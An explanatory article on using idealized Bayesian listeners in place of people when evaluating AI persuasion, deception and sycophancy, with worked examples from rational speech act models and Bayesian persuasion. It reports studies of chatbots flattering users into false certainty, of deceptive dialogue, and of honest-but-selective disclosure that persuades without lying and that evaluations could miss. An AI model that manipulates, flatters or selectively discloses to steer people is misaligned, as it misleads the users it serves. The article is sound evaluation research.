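# Idealized Bayesian listeners as stand-ins for humans in AI evaluations

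## What is an idealized Bayesian listener, and why test an AI on one?

An idealized Bayesian listener is a computer program, or sometimes just a set of equations, that receives messages and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for learning from evidence. It is idealized in that moods and forgetting don't affect its beliefs. Economists and cognitive scientists developed such listeners to study how people inform and persuade one another. Researchers now also use them to study AI systems, mainly large language models (which run chatbots such as ChatGPT), with the listener replacing the person the AI would inform, persuade or flatter.

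An evaluation needs some kind of listener, because nobody can tell from a message alone how it will affect its reader. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted the manipulative tactics in an AI model's messages and measured whether the people who talked with it changed their beliefs or behaviour. The number of tactics did not consistently predict these changes. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, needed nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, overseen by an ethics committee, to assess just one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

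Smaller trials run into trouble too. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) planned 200 games per condition for an experiment in which people tried to persuade other people. So many participants dropped out that the full sample would have been "impractically expensive", and the team halved its target. It collected 413 games and could use 184 of them.

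More money would not solve the ethical problem with trials on people. Experimenters may not cause real harm to participants, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so these trials must use mild substitutes for the outcomes that worry safety researchers. No ethics board would let a team induce delusions in volunteers to measure how long it takes. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes testing manipulative AI on consenting participants or on synthetic personas. Synthetic personas and idealized listeners are both simulated targets, meaning software that stands in for the person the AI is talking to.

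### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects three quantities. The prior is the probability that the listener gives a claim before a message arrives, and the posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the message would be if the claim were true. The listener compares this with how probable the message would be if the claim were false, and uses the comparison to update the prior to the posterior.

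The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(message if the claim is true) / P(message if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the numbers in this example. A user wonders whether vaccines are safe and starts at even odds, 1 to 1. Each finding in the news is favourable with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are not, so a favourable finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One favourable finding moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.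 A second moves them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. An unfavourable finding multiplies the odds by 2/3, which exactly cancels a favourable one. To become 99% sure, the user needs twelve more findings on one side than on the other.

The prior sets a user's starting odds, and the likelihood determines how much a finding changes them. A user who began at 10% would multiply her odds by the same 1.5 after one favourable finding, but would end up at only 14%.

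### What the listener assumes about the speaker

In that example, the findings reached the user directly. In a conversation, a speaker chooses what to pass on, so the likelihood has to be the probability that *this speaker* would send this message if the claim were true. Bayes' rule doesn't provide that probability, so whoever builds the listener must assume how the speaker chooses. Two listeners with the same prior can therefore draw different conclusions from the same sentence if their builders made different assumptions about the speaker.

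A naive listener takes messages at face value and ignores the speaker's motives. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the naive user assumes that the chatbot picks a finding at random and reports it truthfully, so the user gives each report as much weight as the finding itself. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a naive listener who assumes that any fact the speaker states is true with probability 1−ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. If ε is 0.05, one statement moves this listener from even odds to 19 to 1 that the fact is true. Both listeners reason flawlessly from their assumptions, and "naive" refers only to the assumptions.

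An informed listener allows for how the speaker's motives affect what they say and what they leave out. Suppose the speaker sees two findings, must report one of them truthfully, and always reports a favourable one if there is one. The chance that at least one of the two is favourable is 0.84 if vaccines are safe and 0.64 if they are not. A favourable report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 1.5, and the informed listener's belief that vaccines are safe rises from 50% to 57%, while the naive listener's rises to 60%. An unfavourable report means that both findings were unfavourable, so the informed listener's belief falls to 31%, while the naive listener's falls only to 40%.

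Accounting for a speaker's motives can reverse the direction of an update. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) built a game called the Stick Contest, in which a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant who earns a reward if the judge says "longer" may show one stick. Suppose the contestant shows a six-inch stick. At face value, that is mild evidence for "longer". But a contestant with a nine-inch stick would have shown it, so the other four are probably short, and a judge who accounts for this becomes *less* inclined to say "longer" than before.

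Both examples of the informed listener take the speaker's motive as known, but a listener can also infer it. Chandra and colleagues' informed user starts out with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is (how often it picks its answer to agree with her), and she updates her estimate of this along with her belief about vaccines.

### Three jobs for one kind of listener

Researchers use these listeners as targets for persuasion, as a way to measure deception, and as simulated users. Moore and colleagues had people and an AI model try to talk a "rational bot" into choosing a particular policy proposal. Abdulhai and colleagues score a speaker's deception by the gap between the listener's beliefs and the facts, which they call belief misalignment. Their equations describe an idealized listener, but in the test dialogues a language model plays the listener and another language model estimates the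 listener's beliefs at every turn. Chandra and colleagues simulate 100-round conversations between a user and a flattering chatbot and count how often the user becomes at least 99% sure of something false.

When the listener actually runs on a fixed rule, as the rational bot and the simulated chatbot user do, the experimenter knows what it believes, because the experimenter set its starting beliefs and wrote the rule that changes them. People have to be asked what they believe, and asking can affect their answers. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their belief after every message, and they warn that the repeated question may have changed the answers. Many of their topics, such as whether social media make people stupid, also have no agreed answer to check beliefs against. With an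 idealized listener, the experimenter knows which claim is true in the simulated world, or which option best serves the values assigned to the bot, and can measure how far the listener ended up from it.

The other advantage is that tests can be repeated exactly. The rational bot chooses by applying a fixed rule to its assigned values and the facts it has received, so the same disclosures always produce the same choice, apart from a little noise from the language model that sorts incoming messages into disclosures and questions. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy with everything else held constant, which no one could do with people. The bot's strictness also excludes other explanations for a persuader's success. Charm and appeals to authority have no effect on it, so a persuader who wins must have given it the right facts. The rational bot's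 designers acknowledge that this strictness makes it less realistic.

Some researchers see the lack of realism as an advantage. Chandra and colleagues call the ideal Bayesian an upper bound on how robust people can be. They argue that if a perfect reasoner falls for a sycophantic chatbot, nobody should be surprised when people do. This is a persuasive warning, but calling it an upper bound is too strong. The bound holds only if every human departure from Bayes' rule makes people easier to mislead, and some make them harder to mislead. A person who changes her mind less than the evidence warrants, or who gets bored and ends the conversation, will take longer to reach 99% confidence than the ideal user does.

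An LLM-played target is a language model prompted to play a person. Unlike an idealized listener, it talks, and emotion or mere repetition can sway it, which makes it seem more lifelike. But the experimenter does not set its prior, and no known rule determines how far a given argument should move it. The experimenter can learn its belief only by asking, and the answer is more generated text. Judges must then decide whether it resembles a person. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a test of how AI systems affect their users, had ten experts rate the realism of the simulated users in 86 conversations, and the average rating was 3.07 out of 4. An idealized listener would score badly on such a scale, but its builders can list how it differs from a person.

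### Four ways to be right about people

A result from a simulated listener matters for safety to the extent that it carries over to people, which it can do in four ways. The *direction* carries over if a change in the AI or the conversation moves people's beliefs the same way it moves the listener's. The *size* carries over if people's beliefs start at about the same level as the listener's and move about as far. The *ranking* carries over if people would put a set of AI systems in the same order as the listener does, say from least to most persuasive. The *mechanism* carries over if the effect has the same cause in people as in the listener, so that removing the cause would remove the effect in both.

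Checking any of these requires data from people, which the simulation was supposed to spare researchers from collecting. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. Where no human benchmark exists, *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends that researchers treat simulated results as hypotheses and test them on whatever small human samples they can get.

The clearest figures come from targets played by LLMs, though the logic applies to any simulated target. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) substituted language models for the participants in an experiment where people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. They then compared reliance across fifteen combinations of subject and wording. One model, Qwen 72B, ranked the fifteen in nearly the same order as people did, with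 a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement), but its reliance rates differed from theirs by 30.9 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded confident, people relied on it 6.8 points more for mathematics than for law. Qwen 72B's difference was in the same direction but nearly eight times as large, at 53.6 points.

The same data also showed the opposite failure. A rule that predicts no difference between subjects missed the human differences by 4.6 points on average, while Mistral Small, the closest of the four models in that comparison, missed them by 8.3. An evaluation that measures only the size of the errors can therefore rank a predictor that predicts no direction above one that does.

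Ranking AI systems is harder than getting each effect's direction right. Suppose one persuader moves a simulated listener by 10 points and people by 12, while another moves the listener by 6 and people by 15. Both directions are right, but the order is wrong. The order would be right if the simulated target's error were the same for every system, but it seldom is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderate ones, so a comparison between two agents with different strengths could be biased toward either one. In the belief-tracing study, Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders on three simulated targets. One persuader, which only repeated that the proposition was true (or false), came first against one target, second against another and last against the third.

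A good fit can most easily mislead us about mechanism. When Barnett and colleagues ran the Stick Contest with 723 people, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. For them, weak evidence backfired, lowering belief to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. It did not move belief among the other 33%. The informed-listener account predicts this pattern. But across all participants, the judgments were fitted just as well by a rival model with no speaker, in which people mark down any evidence below a minimum strength. The informed-listener model fitted better only when it used each person's expectations about the contestant, and then only slightly. The two accounts imply different remedies. If the informed-listener account is right, weak evidence should stop backfiring once people believe the speaker is neutral, whereas on the rival account it would still backfire.

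Even if a model gets the mechanism right, it can get the size of the effect wrong. Suppose people really did update like the naive user who needs twelve extra findings to become 99% sure. That number depends on likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5, which Chandra and colleagues describe as arbitrary but plausible. With likelihoods of 7/10 and 3/10, the user would need only six. The user would reason in the same way and drift in the same direction, but a forecast of how many conversations it takes to mislead someone would be off by a factor of two.

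## Do people interpret words as rational speech act models predict?

To apply Bayes' rule, modellers need a likelihood for every message, and in the vaccine example they chose one themselves. Rational speech act (RSA) models derive the likelihoods from a theory of how people choose their words. The theory goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation calls for, and that listeners count on this. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives the example of a man who complains that he has hurt his finger. Listeners assume he doesn't mean his thumb, because "thumb" would have been just as easy to say.

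Linguists call inferences that go beyond the literal meaning of the words pragmatic. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put the theory into equations and tested them on people, and other researchers have since built RSA models of metaphor and exaggeration. The experiments on single words support a weaker claim than that of Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), who write in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that the framework's predictions "consistently prove correct".

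### From a word to an object

Most of these experiments use a reference game. A speaker and a listener see the same few objects, the speaker describes one of them with a single word, and the listener has to pick it out. An RSA model of the game starts with a literal listener, L0, who knows what the words mean and nothing else. L0 divides its belief evenly among the objects that the word fits:

L0(object | word) = 1 / (number of objects the word fits), or 0 if the word does not fit this object

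The pragmatic speaker, S1, wants L0 to choose the right object, and so prefers words that leave few candidates:

S1(word | object) ∝ L0(object | word)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities. The exponent α is the speaker's rationality parameter. When α is 0, the speaker picks at random among the words that fit. The higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most informative word.

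The pragmatic listener, L1, then applies Bayes' rule with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihood:

L1(object | word) ∝ S1(word | object) × P(object)

P(object) is the prior probability that a speaker would want to mention this object. Experimenters estimate it by asking people who haven't yet heard an intelligible word which object a speaker is most likely to mean, and they call the result salience.

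Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. The pragmatic listener considers how likely the speaker would be to say "blue" for each of them. With α at 1, a speaker who means the blue circle gives "blue" a score of 1/2 and "circle" a score of 1, since only one object is a circle, and therefore says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. If all three objects are equally salient, the pragmatic listener weighs 1/2 against 1/3 and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

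This preference is mild and depends on α and the prior. Raising α to 4 increases the probability of the blue square to 0.89, and at α = 0 the listener returns to an even split. If the circle is so eye-catching that speakers mention it twice as often as either square, the probability of the blue square drops to 0.43 and the listener favours the circle. An RSA model can therefore predict that people will make the *un*pragmatic choice, so it is harder to treat its successes as evidence of pragmatic reasoning.

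### How much the pragmatic layer adds

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each one trial. The 206 speakers bet on which word they would use for an object. The 263 listeners heard a word and bet on which object it meant. Another 276 people did the salience task. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. The listeners' correlation was still 0.87 without the predictions of 0% and 100%, which any model given the words' meanings would get right.

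In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the displays from that experiment and found that most could not test the pragmatic layer. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In another 40%, reasoning about the speaker could not settle which object the word meant. Only about 17% worked like the blue square example, where reasoning about the speaker singles out one object. Frank and Goodman had also not compared their model with a simpler one.

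Sikos and colleagues compared the RSA listener with a simpler model in three experiments. The simpler model was a literal listener that also takes salience into account, which is equivalent to an RSA listener with α set to 0. In the first experiment, 3,374 people each completed one trial, spread over 24 combinations of display and word. Speakers behaved much as the RSA model predicts: 97% used a shape word when it was the more informative choice, and 89% used a colour word when that was more informative. Listeners' choices, however, fit the literal model slightly better over all conditions, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87 for the RSA model. In the eight conditions where the two models disagree, the correlations were 0.84 for the literal model and 0.69 for the RSA model.

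One type of display shows how an RSA model can fit well for the wrong reason. Listeners saw two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and heard "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so a listener who reasons about the speaker should choose a boot. But 79% of listeners chose the mitt, the odd one out. The RSA model's predictions for such displays had a correlation of 0.92 with listeners' choices. This was because 69% of people in the salience task had also picked the mitt, and this prior outweighed the model's reasoning about the speaker. When Sikos and colleagues made the prior equal for all objects, the correlation became −0.99.

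The displays that matched the worked example had a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. If the objects are equally salient, as they roughly were here, the RSA model with α = 1 predicts that 60% of listeners will choose the blue boot on hearing either "blue" or "boot".

| Experiment by Sikos and colleagues | Chose the blue boot after "blue" | Chose the blue boot after "boot" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% of 97 | 46% of 90 |
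| Second | 64% of 240 | 45% of 240 |
| Third | 61% of 99 | 37% of 101 |
| RSA prediction | 60% | 60% |

In their third experiment, Sikos and colleagues tried to make people put in more effort by telling them that a supervillain had planted a bomb in their city and that a partner from the bomb squad was helping them disarm it. Participants rated this version more engaging than the plain one (88 against 81 out of 100), but most still chose the green boot in response to "boot". Sikos and colleagues came to regard the even split for "blue" in their first experiment as a fluke. Even so, they found signs of pragmatic reasoning in only two of the 24 conditions, both with colour words.

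The RSA model does not distinguish an adjective like "blue" from a noun like "boot". Sikos and colleagues suspect that people expect a noun when someone names an object, so an adjective surprises them and makes them think about why the speaker chose it. The researchers doubt that adding this expectation to the model's speaker would fix the prediction.

The comparison may unfairly favour the literal model, because the salience task asks which object a speaker means, so its answers may already include some reasoning about speakers. An earlier experiment by Qing and Franke, which Sikos and colleagues reanalyse, also gives better evidence of pragmatic listening. In that experiment, 64% of listeners who heard "green" chose a green circle over a green square, although salience alone favoured the square and only 12% of people in the salience task had picked the circle. People can evidently make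 the inference, but they usually don't in a one-off game with a stranger.

### Three kinds of listener behind one average

Franke and Degen asked whether individual people reason like the RSA listener or whether only their average answers match it. They gave each listener 66 trials with pictures of monsters and robots in hats and scarves, and analysed the answers of 51 people. Speakers could send only four messages ("green monster", "purple monster", "red hat" and "blue hat"), so they could not say "robot" or "scarf".

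In the simple trials, a listener might see a robot and a green monster, both in red hats, and receive the message "red hat". The robot is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent "green monster" instead. Listeners chose the robot or its equivalent 77% of the time. To choose the robot, they need only assume that speakers pick at random among true messages. Such a speaker would send "red hat" every time for the robot and half the time for the monster.

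In the complex trials, a listener might see a green monster in a red hat, another green monster in a blue hat and a robot in a red hat, and receive the message "green monster". A speaker who chose at random would send that message equally often for either monster. The listener has to realise that an informative speaker would have sent "blue hat" for the second monster, because only that monster wears one. Listeners chose correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 46% on trials where they could only guess. The blue square example requires this harder kind of inference, which may help explain why so many of Sikos and colleagues' listeners were close to chance.

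The RSA model fitted the average choices of speakers and listeners almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But when Franke and Degen modelled how each person reasoned, they estimated that about 30% of listeners were literal, 56% assumed a speaker who picks true messages at random, and only 14% reasoned as the RSA listener does. The data favoured this mixture over a population with 95% RSA listeners by more than 30 billion to one. Speakers were much closer to the theory. In a companion experiment with 50 speakers, an estimated 84% chose messages as the RSA speaker would.

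The estimates assume that each person reasons the same way throughout, which is plausible here because listeners did not improve with practice. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, found that logical reasoning ability and Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what others think, both help people reason better in this kind of task.

When an RSA listener stands in for a person, the mix of listeners in the population matters more than the correlation. If a message misleads only people who make the harder inference, a test on an RSA listener would count it as misleading, even though most people in a population like Franke and Degen's would miss the inference and so not be misled.

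### When the speaker wants to persuade

A cooperative speaker wants the listener to learn the truth. A persuader wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, and Barnett and colleagues add this to the RSA speaker as a second goal:

U(evidence) = ln L0(true state | evidence) + β × ln L0(desired conclusion | evidence)

The speaker chooses each piece of evidence with probability proportional to exp(α × U). The new parameter β measures how much the speaker cares about persuading. When β is 0, the model reduces to the ordinary RSA speaker.

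In their Stick Contest, the first term drops out because all the sticks are equally informative. The contestant can show only one of the five real sticks, and each reveals one fact about the set. With α fixed at 1, a contestant who wants the verdict "longer" shows a stick with probability proportional to L0("longer" | stick)^β.

The value of β that best fitted people's judgments was 2.26. A contestant with that β who held a nine-inch stick and a six-inch stick would show the nine-inch one about twice as often. This ratio assumes that every length from one to nine inches is equally likely for each stick. A judge who takes the stick at face value then becomes 74% sure that the average is above five inches after seeing the nine-inch stick, and 54% sure after seeing the six-inch one. In the researchers' simulations, the larger the β that a judge expects, the longer the sticks that backfire, and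 with β at 100 even an eight-inch stick does.

Before judging anything, participants saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one they expected each contestant to show first. Two-thirds expected the strongest stick, and weak evidence backfired for them but not for the rest. Barnett and colleagues then fitted a model that blended a naive judge with an informed one to each group. The best blend was 99% informed for people who had expected the strongest stick and 10% informed for the others.

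This is better evidence that people reason about speakers than most reference games provide, because the model predicted which people would show the effect. But the researchers measured people's expectations rather than changing them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were. The model also scored only slightly better than the one without a speaker, and that difference is uncertain. On a measure that penalises complicated models, where lower is better, the scores were −16.4 and −13.3, with standard errors of about 9.

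It probably helped that the game made the speaker's motives clear. Participants knew what each contestant stood to gain, and they had just imagined themselves in the contestant's place. Sikos and colleagues' listeners had neither advantage. Barnett and colleagues do not claim that people reason about motives spontaneously, and they expect such reasoning to be more common in some settings than in others. For instance, people who don't know that a chatbot has an agenda may well take its evidence at face value.

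### Language models in the speaker's place

AI researchers have mostly used RSA models to study how language models talk. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, with an RSA speaker in 2,940 reference games. Each game had seven pieces of furniture that differed in features such as size and colour, and both speakers scored possible descriptions of one piece. The rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.74, but the ordinary correlation was only 0.30. Much of the agreement arose because both speakers distinguished descriptions the language model might itself produce from ones the researchers had assembled by rule. Among the descriptions the model might produce, the two rankings matched poorly.

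Llama also tended to prefer full, literal descriptions to the short ones that the RSA speaker favours. Jian and Siddharth treat this as a weakness in a pragmatic speaker, but they leave tests with human listeners to future work. If most people interpret words as literally as the reference games suggest, a full description might serve them better than a short one.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, study something closer to flattery. Their scenarios involve a person who has, say, baked a cake and asks what someone thought of it. The speaker's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the language model chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". An RSA model of polite speech, which Yoon and colleagues had developed for people, explains the choice by three goals:

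U(phrase) = ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × self-presentation

Informativeness is how well a listener can infer the real opinion from the phrase, and kindness is how favourable an opinion the listener infers. Self-presentation is how well the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights on these three goals that best explain each language model's choices.

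Yoon and colleagues found a φ of 0.49 in people asked to be informative and 0.37 in people asked to be kind. The same instructions produced a much larger gap in Claude, Gemini and GPT models from early 2025. Letting a model reason before it answered raised its φ by about 0.2 when it had no particular instructions. But when models were told to make the other person feel good, φ fell sharply and self-presentation gained weight, while informativeness and kindness had little weight. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy would produce this pattern. They suggest checking for it in models that developers have deliberately trained to flatter, which would be a much stronger test.

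The human data in this comparison come from speakers. The listener is a mathematical model, and nobody asked real bakers what they understood by "not amazing". The weights therefore describe how a language model's choices would affect an RSA listener. They show that the language model's way of speaking changes with its instructions, but not whether it gives real people a false idea of their baking.

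A model's skill as a speaker is also not a reliable guide to its skill as a listener. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 language models in both roles, without fitting an RSA model. One task used questions with a false assumption, such as asking the age of the current king of France. On one set of German political questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in 2% of its own answers, but when it judged whether answers had done so, it agreed with human annotators more than 30% of the time. Many other models were also better judges than speakers. On a task about choosing between words such as "the" and "a", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose perfectly but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. The annotators supplied correct labels for some of the answers, but no experiment measured what people came to believe from reading them.

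### Which utterances and which speakers

Only the reference games and the Stick Contest compare an RSA listener with human listeners, and they cover a narrow range of messages. When a word fits just one object, the RSA listener predicts people's responses almost perfectly, but so does a literal listener. When a word is ambiguous and the speaker is cooperative, the pragmatic layer has helped predict the average response to colour words and to messages from a short list that both speaker and listener can see. It has predicted responses poorly for nouns and for displays where one object stands out. When the speaker is trying to persuade, it has predicted how listeners respond to true evidence if they know the speaker's goal and expect the strongest evidence first.

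AI persuaders seldom meet these conditions. They write at length, they can say false things, and the people they talk to may not know what they want. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) also reports that listeners interpret messages differently depending on whether they think the speaker is a child or an adult. An evaluator who wants an RSA listener to represent a chatbot's users would therefore have to find out what those users expect of chatbots. The evaluator should also run a literal listener on the same messages. When the two listeners disagree about a one-word description, people's interpretations mostly match the literal listener's.

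## Do people respond to persuasion as Bayesian receivers do?

Bayesian persuasion is a theory from economics in which the listener already knows how the speaker chooses what to say, rather than having to work it out as in an RSA model. The speaker, called the sender, announces and commits to a rule for revealing information. The listener, called the receiver, uses the rule to update her beliefs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that a sender can often benefit from persuading such a receiver, even though she reasons perfectly and knows that the sender chose the rule to suit himself. But the theory's predictions can depend on her following Bayes' rule exactly. When economists examined how students played the receiver, only about a quarter came close to doing so.

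### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants the judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation, such as by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the result honestly.

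Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then receive a "guilty" result. A "guilty" result is right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and knows exactly how the investigation works.

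The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief, because Bayes' rule requires her posteriors to average out to her prior. Her probability of guilt is 0 for 40% of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60%, which averages 0.3. But he can choose how to spread her beliefs around that average. Making her certain that 40% of defendants are innocent loses him no convictions, because she would have acquitted them anyway. He also has no reason to make her more than 50% sure that the others are guilty, because 50% is enough for her to convict. In general, when the prior is below the threshold for action, the sender can get the action he wants with a probability of at most the prior divided by the threshold, here 0.3/0.5.

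The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict for 70 of 100 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without it. The prosecutor has changed 60 verdicts without lying, so an evaluation that tested only for false statements would not detect a problem.

The result depends on three assumptions. One is commitment, which means the prosecutor cannot change the investigation or hide its result once he has seen it. If he could choose his report after learning the truth, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals publish a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A chatbot meets the assumption partly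 at best, because its training shapes how it tends to present evidence but its users can't inspect the rule it follows.

The second assumption is that the persuader and the listener share a prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how many defendants are guilty, although the judge does. Even a small mistake can ruin his plan. If he designed the investigation for 30% and the true figure were 29%, a "guilty" result would leave the judge 48.8% sure of guilt, and she would acquit everyone.

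The third assumption is that the judge updates exactly and then makes the best choice. She is indifferent between the two verdicts whenever she convicts, and the theory assumes she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender with full commitment does at least as well as a sender using any other form of communication with the same receiver, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what senders can gain. This bound assumes a Bayesian receiver, as does Chandra and colleagues' bound on how well people can resist a flattering chatbot.

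### What happens when the judge is slightly off

The economist David Grether proposed a simple way to describe departures from Bayes' rule in 1980. In the odds form of the rule, it adds an exponent to each term:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If b is below 1, the listener changes her belief too little in response to evidence (under-inference). If a is below 1, she gives too little weight to her prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

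Suppose the judge under-infers slightly, with b at 0.9 and a at 1. The prior odds of guilt are 3/7, and a "guilty" result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. A Bayesian multiplies these and gets odds of exactly 1, a probability of 0.5. This judge raises the likelihood ratio to the power 0.9, which reduces it to about 2.14. Her odds are then 0.92, a probability of 0.48, so she acquits. The conviction rate falls from 60% to zero because her belief differs from a Bayesian's by two percentage points.

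The table compares four judges. The last column gives the conviction rate if the prosecutor knows the judge's exponents and tailors the investigation to her.

| Judge | Belief after "guilty" | Convictions with the original investigation | Convictions with an investigation designed for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| Under-inference (a = 1, b = 0.9) | 0.48 | 0% | 57% |
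| Base-rate neglect (a = 0.9, b = 1) | 0.52 | 60% | 63% |
| Both (a = 0.9, b = 0.9) | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |

A model that treats people as ideal Bayesian listeners can predict their beliefs almost correctly and still be completely wrong about what they do. This can happen when a decision depends on whether a belief passes a threshold and the persuader aims just above it. A small error in the predicted belief can then reverse the predicted decision. The same error would matter little for a prediction about beliefs, or about a decision where beliefs are far from the threshold.

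The under-inferring judge is also not much harder to persuade than the Bayesian. The prosecutor only has to say "guilty" for 39% of innocent defendants instead of 43% to recover nearly all his convictions. Similarly, an AI persuader tuned on a Bayesian listener could fail completely with people, and an evaluator might conclude that it was harmless when a slight adjustment would make it effective.

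Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, study framing, by which they mean wording (such as an advertising slogan) that shifts the receiver's prior without giving evidence. They prove that a tiny change in the prior can make the sender's payoff jump if the sender's rule for revealing information is fixed, but that the payoff changes smoothly if the sender can choose the best rule for each prior. Their method uses language models to estimate how a slogan affects people's beliefs, so small errors in those estimates can sharply reduce the sender's payoff if the rule is fixed, but not if the sender can adapt it.

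*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the theory to a broad class of receivers who update incorrectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best rule by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the plot. The height of that curve at the prior is the most the sender can expect. De Clippel and Zhang proved that the method still works if one first replaces each Bayesian posterior with the belief the receiver would actually hold, provided that this belief depends only on the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Grether's formula meets this condition because the prior and the Bayesian posterior together determine the likelihood ratio. The condition excludes receivers who respond to the wording of a message as well as to the evidence in it.

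They also studied when persuasion harms the receiver. It can't harm a Bayesian on average, because she could always ignore the message, but it can harm the judge with base-rate neglect. When the prosecutor designs the investigation for her, she convicts 33 innocent people out of every 100 defendants and is right 67% of the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored it. She also convicts more often than Kamenica and Gentzkow's upper bound for a Bayesian.

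### Students, an urn and a rule

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the theory in a laboratory in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022). An urn held two blue balls and one red one, and the computer drew one at random. The receiver guessed its colour and earned $2 if she was right. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour. Before the draw, the sender set how often each message would follow a red ball and a blue ball. The receiver saw these settings and decided what she would guess after each possible message.

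This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3 that the ball is red. The sender's best rule is to send "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A Bayesian receiver would then guess red two-thirds of the time.

Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 students at New York University for six versions of the game. Each student played 25 rounds in a fixed role, with a new random partner each time, and the analysis used the last ten rounds. The versions differed in whether senders could misreport the ball's colour or only withhold it, and in how likely the announced rule was to determine the message (20%, 80% or 100%). When the announced rule didn't determine the message, a rule that the sender could secretly revise after seeing the ball did.

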